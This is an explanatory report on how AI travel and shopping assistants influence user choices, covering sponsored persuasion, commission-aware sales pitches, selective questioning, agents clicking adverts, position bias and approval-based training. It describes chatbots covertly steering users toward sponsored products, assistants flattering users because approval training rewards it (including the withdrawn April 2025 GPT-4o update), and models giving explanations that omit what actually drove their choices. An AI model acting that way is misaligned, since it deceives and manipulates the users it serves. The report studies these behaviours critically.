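Placing sponsored books first in the chat had no clear effect compared with search, but having the chatbot argue for them had a very large effect. Adding labels did not reduce this effect by a statistically significant amount. Only 22% of people who used the persuading chatbot without labels reported any bias. A rule that requires labels therefore protects users much less once a chatbot can argue for the sponsored product.

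The harm is harder to judge, because people who had been persuaded were as likely as others to keep their book instead of taking $1. Learning about the persuasion reduced the share who kept it by only about five percentage points. Many probably liked the book they got, but they never found out what they would have chosen with impartial advice.

An assistant can also steer people by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose a traveller values a pool at £10 and a quiet room at £40. One hotel is noisy, has a pool and pays for promotion, while the other is quiet and has no pool. The assistant asks, "Would you like a pool?" and the traveller truthfully says yes. If nobody mentions noise, an unbiased ranking based on the conversation will put the noisy hotel first, and an auditor who checked only that ranking would find nothing wrong. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026)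 examines this kind of steering with simulated shoppers and makes no claim about how much real ones lose.

### When the booking site runs the assistant

Booking.com, Expedia and Trip.com have all introduced travel assistants. On a results page, a traveller can still see hotels ranked below the top one, but an assistant may mention only the top one. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) points out that there is no place for a "sponsored" tag when the advice is a single sentence. The site's usual tests won't reveal poor recommendations, because bookings rise whether the assistant finds a better match or convincingly promotes a worse one.

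Liu proposes to measure steering by showing the same traveller the same trip twice, with different descriptions. In a simulation, one description was a sales message written by a language model that knew about commissions, and the other was a plain list of facts. A second model played the traveller and reported impressions, such as how well the trip seemed to fit. A fixed rule turned these impressions into a decision. It let the description change the trip's apparent value by at most 5% of the traveller's budget, or £50 for someone with £1,000 to spend. In 143 borderline cases, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points. With a different model as the traveller, the increase was 3.5 points.

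The figures don't measure how much any real site steers its customers. Both travellers were small, freely available models, and Liu picked cases where a slight push could change the decision. The two descriptions differed in tone as well as in whether the writer was told about commissions, so ordinary sales language may explain part of the gap. A regulator with access to a real assistant could separate the two effects by having it write the same pitch with and without the commission rates.

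### An independent assistant still has preferences

Even when sellers pay nothing, an assistant has to weigh price against quality. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) measured how twelve models do this, from small open ones to Claude Fable 5. In each trial, a model read a traveller's request and recommended one of five invented hotels. All were four-star hotels near the city centre, and the researchers randomly varied their ratings, prices, reviews and other features. In the main test, each model made 3,024 choices, each for a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability.

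The last column of the table converts each effect into dollars. Raising the price by $120 a night lowered the chance of a recommendation by 30 percentage points, so each extra dollar lowered it by about 0.25 points. An effect of 11.6 points is therefore equivalent to a price difference of about $46 a night.

| Change to the hotel | Effect on chance of recommendation | Worth per night |
|---|---|---|
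| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 points | $126 |
| Guest rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +10.1 points | $40 |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 points | $46 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 points | $33 |
| Recent review | +1.6 points | $6 |
| Managers reply to reviews | +0.1 points | About zero |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 points | −$7 |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 points | – |

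Ratings and price matter most to human guests too. But environmental certificates ranked third for the models, while published studies find that they matter little to people. Managers' replies did not affect the models' choices, and the models were slightly less likely to choose chain hotels, though human guests tend to find both reassuring. In the Expedia estimates, being part of a chain made a hotel considerably more likely to be booked.

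Some of the weight the models gave to certificates was appropriate, because a third of the requests came from the couple who cared about sustainability. But the models also treated a certificate as worth $37 a night to the family, who had said only that they were watching their budget.

Baig and colleagues compared the models with earlier studies of people, so nobody knows what human guests would have chosen from the same cards. Two of the three researchers work for a hospitality company. The cards also had no photographs or review text, which might change how both people and models choose.

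Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, used 179 real New York hotels and 28 models. Each of 3,600 tasks offered two or three rooms, and every model saw each task again with the options in a different order. For choices between two rooms, Kireyev fitted this formula:

chance of choosing A = σ[c + f(price of A) − f(price of B) + γ × (features of A − features of B)]

Here σ turns any number into a probability, c is a tendency to pick the first option, f is the effect of price, and γ is the weight on each other feature. Dividing the weight on review scores by the weight on price shows how much more a model would pay for a better-reviewed hotel.

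In one task, the assistants chose between a three-star hotel at $148 with a review score of 8.0 and a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 picked the cheaper room, and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, picked the more expensive one. Across the two-room tasks, GPT-5.4 booked at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. A traveller who made the same vague request to both could pay very different amounts depending on the assistant.

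At a price of $250, the models valued one extra point on a ten-point review scale at between $68 and $1,071, with a median of $269. Estimates for human guests range from $0 to about $61. The models therefore seem too willing to spend the traveller's money on quality, though the exact amounts are unreliable. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason first cut its figure from $1,020 to $147. The models' ranking changed much less than the amounts.

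More capable models chose more consistently, but they did not converge on a particular balance between price and quality. A review point was worth $107 in GPT-5.4's choices, compared with $222 for the smaller Mini and $500 for Nano. A company that switches to a cheaper model could therefore change what its users buy without meaning to.

Of the 23 models whose choices depended on the options, eleven preferred all five major chains to similar independent hotels. The number fell to seven once Kireyev accounted for neighbourhood. This seems to contradict Baig and colleagues, but their cards mentioned only "a major international hotel chain", whereas *PriceBench* named real hotels. The models may have learned favourable associations with those names in training.

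PriceBench gives the model no information about the traveller, so it measures how the model chooses when a request is open to interpretation. A detailed request might remove much of the difference. But travellers rarely say how much they would pay for an extra review point, and most of them probably couldn't.

### Adverts and rankings that the assistant reads

An assistant that works for the traveller may still book through a site full of adverts. In *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a mock hotel site with a banner and sponsored listings. They gave each assistant ten requests, such as booking a romantic holiday, ten times each. The table shows each assistant's completed bookings out of 100 attempts.

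| Model | Through the banner | Through a sponsored listing | Through an ordinary listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 9 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 11 |

About three quarters of each model's bookings came through adverts. When the researchers put the banner's text inside an image, GPT-4o clicked on the banner 18 times instead of 59, and its clicks on sponsored listings rose from 12 to 44. The assistants respond mainly to words they can match to the request.

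The study had no version of the site without adverts, so we can't tell how many bookings the adverts caused. The banner promoted a discounted romantic hotel in Paris, which suited several of the requests and also appeared in the ordinary listings. The three models are also old by now. But when the request included "cheap" or "cheapest", all three chose the cheapest hotel 90% to 100% of the time, so a clear instruction was enough to override the adverts.

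The experiment also weakens any remaining case for treating clicks as preferences. When an assistant clicks on a hotel, the click reflects how a model matched some words, and the traveller may never have seen the hotel.

The order of the list can influence an assistant too. Five small models in PriceBench took the first option 88% to 100% of the time, so whoever ranked the options effectively chose for the user. In Baig and colleagues' test, being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average. Most models barely responded to position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 percentage points.

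Booking sites remain a major source of information for assistants. In *The End of Rented Discovery*, Zhu and Chang (2026) collected 1,357 citations in Google Gemini's answers to 156 questions about Tokyo hotels. Booking sites accounted for 55% of the citations overall, 69% for practical questions, such as where to find a cheap hotel, and 44% for questions about what a stay is like. An assistant that takes its candidates from the first page of a booking site can miss hotel C even if it chooses perfectly among them.

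### Training an assistant on approval

Companies can also recreate an engagement objective when they train an assistant to please its users. People rate replies or choose between two of them, a model learns to predict those ratings, and the company adjusts the assistant to produce replies with higher predicted ratings. A thumbs-up is therefore a form of engagement and has some of the same weaknesses as a click.

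Suppose a traveller has picked a hotel and asks the assistant for an opinion. A candid reply mentions the noisy bar downstairs and suggests a better hotel across the street. A flattering reply praises the traveller's choice. Suppose also that 60% of travellers approve of the candid reply and 80% approve of the flattering one. If half of those given the candid reply switch hotels and gain £30 each, the candid reply is worth an average of £15 per traveller, while the flattering reply is worth nothing. Training on approval still favours flattery because travellers rate the reply before their stay.

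Companies normally combine approval with other measures, and the weights matter as much as they do in a feed. Suppose expert graders give the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.65, so the candid reply ranks first on those scores alone. Adding their approval rates of 0.6 and 0.8 with equal weight brings the totals to 1.4 and 1.45, which puts the flattering reply first.

Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. The following month, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers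 felt something was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later said it would block future releases over problems of this kind even when trials looked good.

In its advertising principles of January 2026, OpenAI also says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. That rules out one engagement target, but an assistant can still win a user's approval in a short conversation. The proposed Digital Fairness Act also covers certain interactions with AI that encourage excessive use, but excessive use is a different problem from bad advice given in a brief conversation.

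In the book experiment, people who used any of the chatbots were more satisfied with the experience than people who used search, including those whom the chatbot had steered towards sponsored books. But they were no more confident than search users that their book suited them. A company that trained its chatbot on user satisfaction would have had no reason to stop the steering.

### Checking the assistant's choice

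A traveller can easily check whether a hotel booking meets the price limit and allows free cancellation. Checking whether the assistant chose the best of forty hotels that meet those conditions is much harder, because the traveller would have to look at the other thirty-nine, and the assistant was supposed to save them that work.

An assistant's explanation of its choice is only partly reliable. Baig and colleagues compared the reasons that models gave with the features that changed their choices. The two broadly matched, but the models mentioned a hotel's place in the list in fewer than 1% of their reasons, even though it affected their recommendations. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in up to 55% of its reasons, although brand had very little influence on the models' choices overall.

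Travellers can check an assistant's recommendation more easily if they ask for a table of a few finalists, showing the main drawback of each and any payment the assistant's owner would receive. They could also ask another company's assistant the same thing. If GPT-5.4 picks the $148 room and another model picks the $281 one, the traveller learns that the choice depends on how much they care about quality, and can decide for themselves.

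For a business traveller who needs any decent room within a fixed budget, an assistant that searches widely will probably choose better than a tired person reading the top of a list. The case for letting it book alone is weaker when the choice depends on taste, because the traveller may not know what to ask for until they have seen the alternatives.
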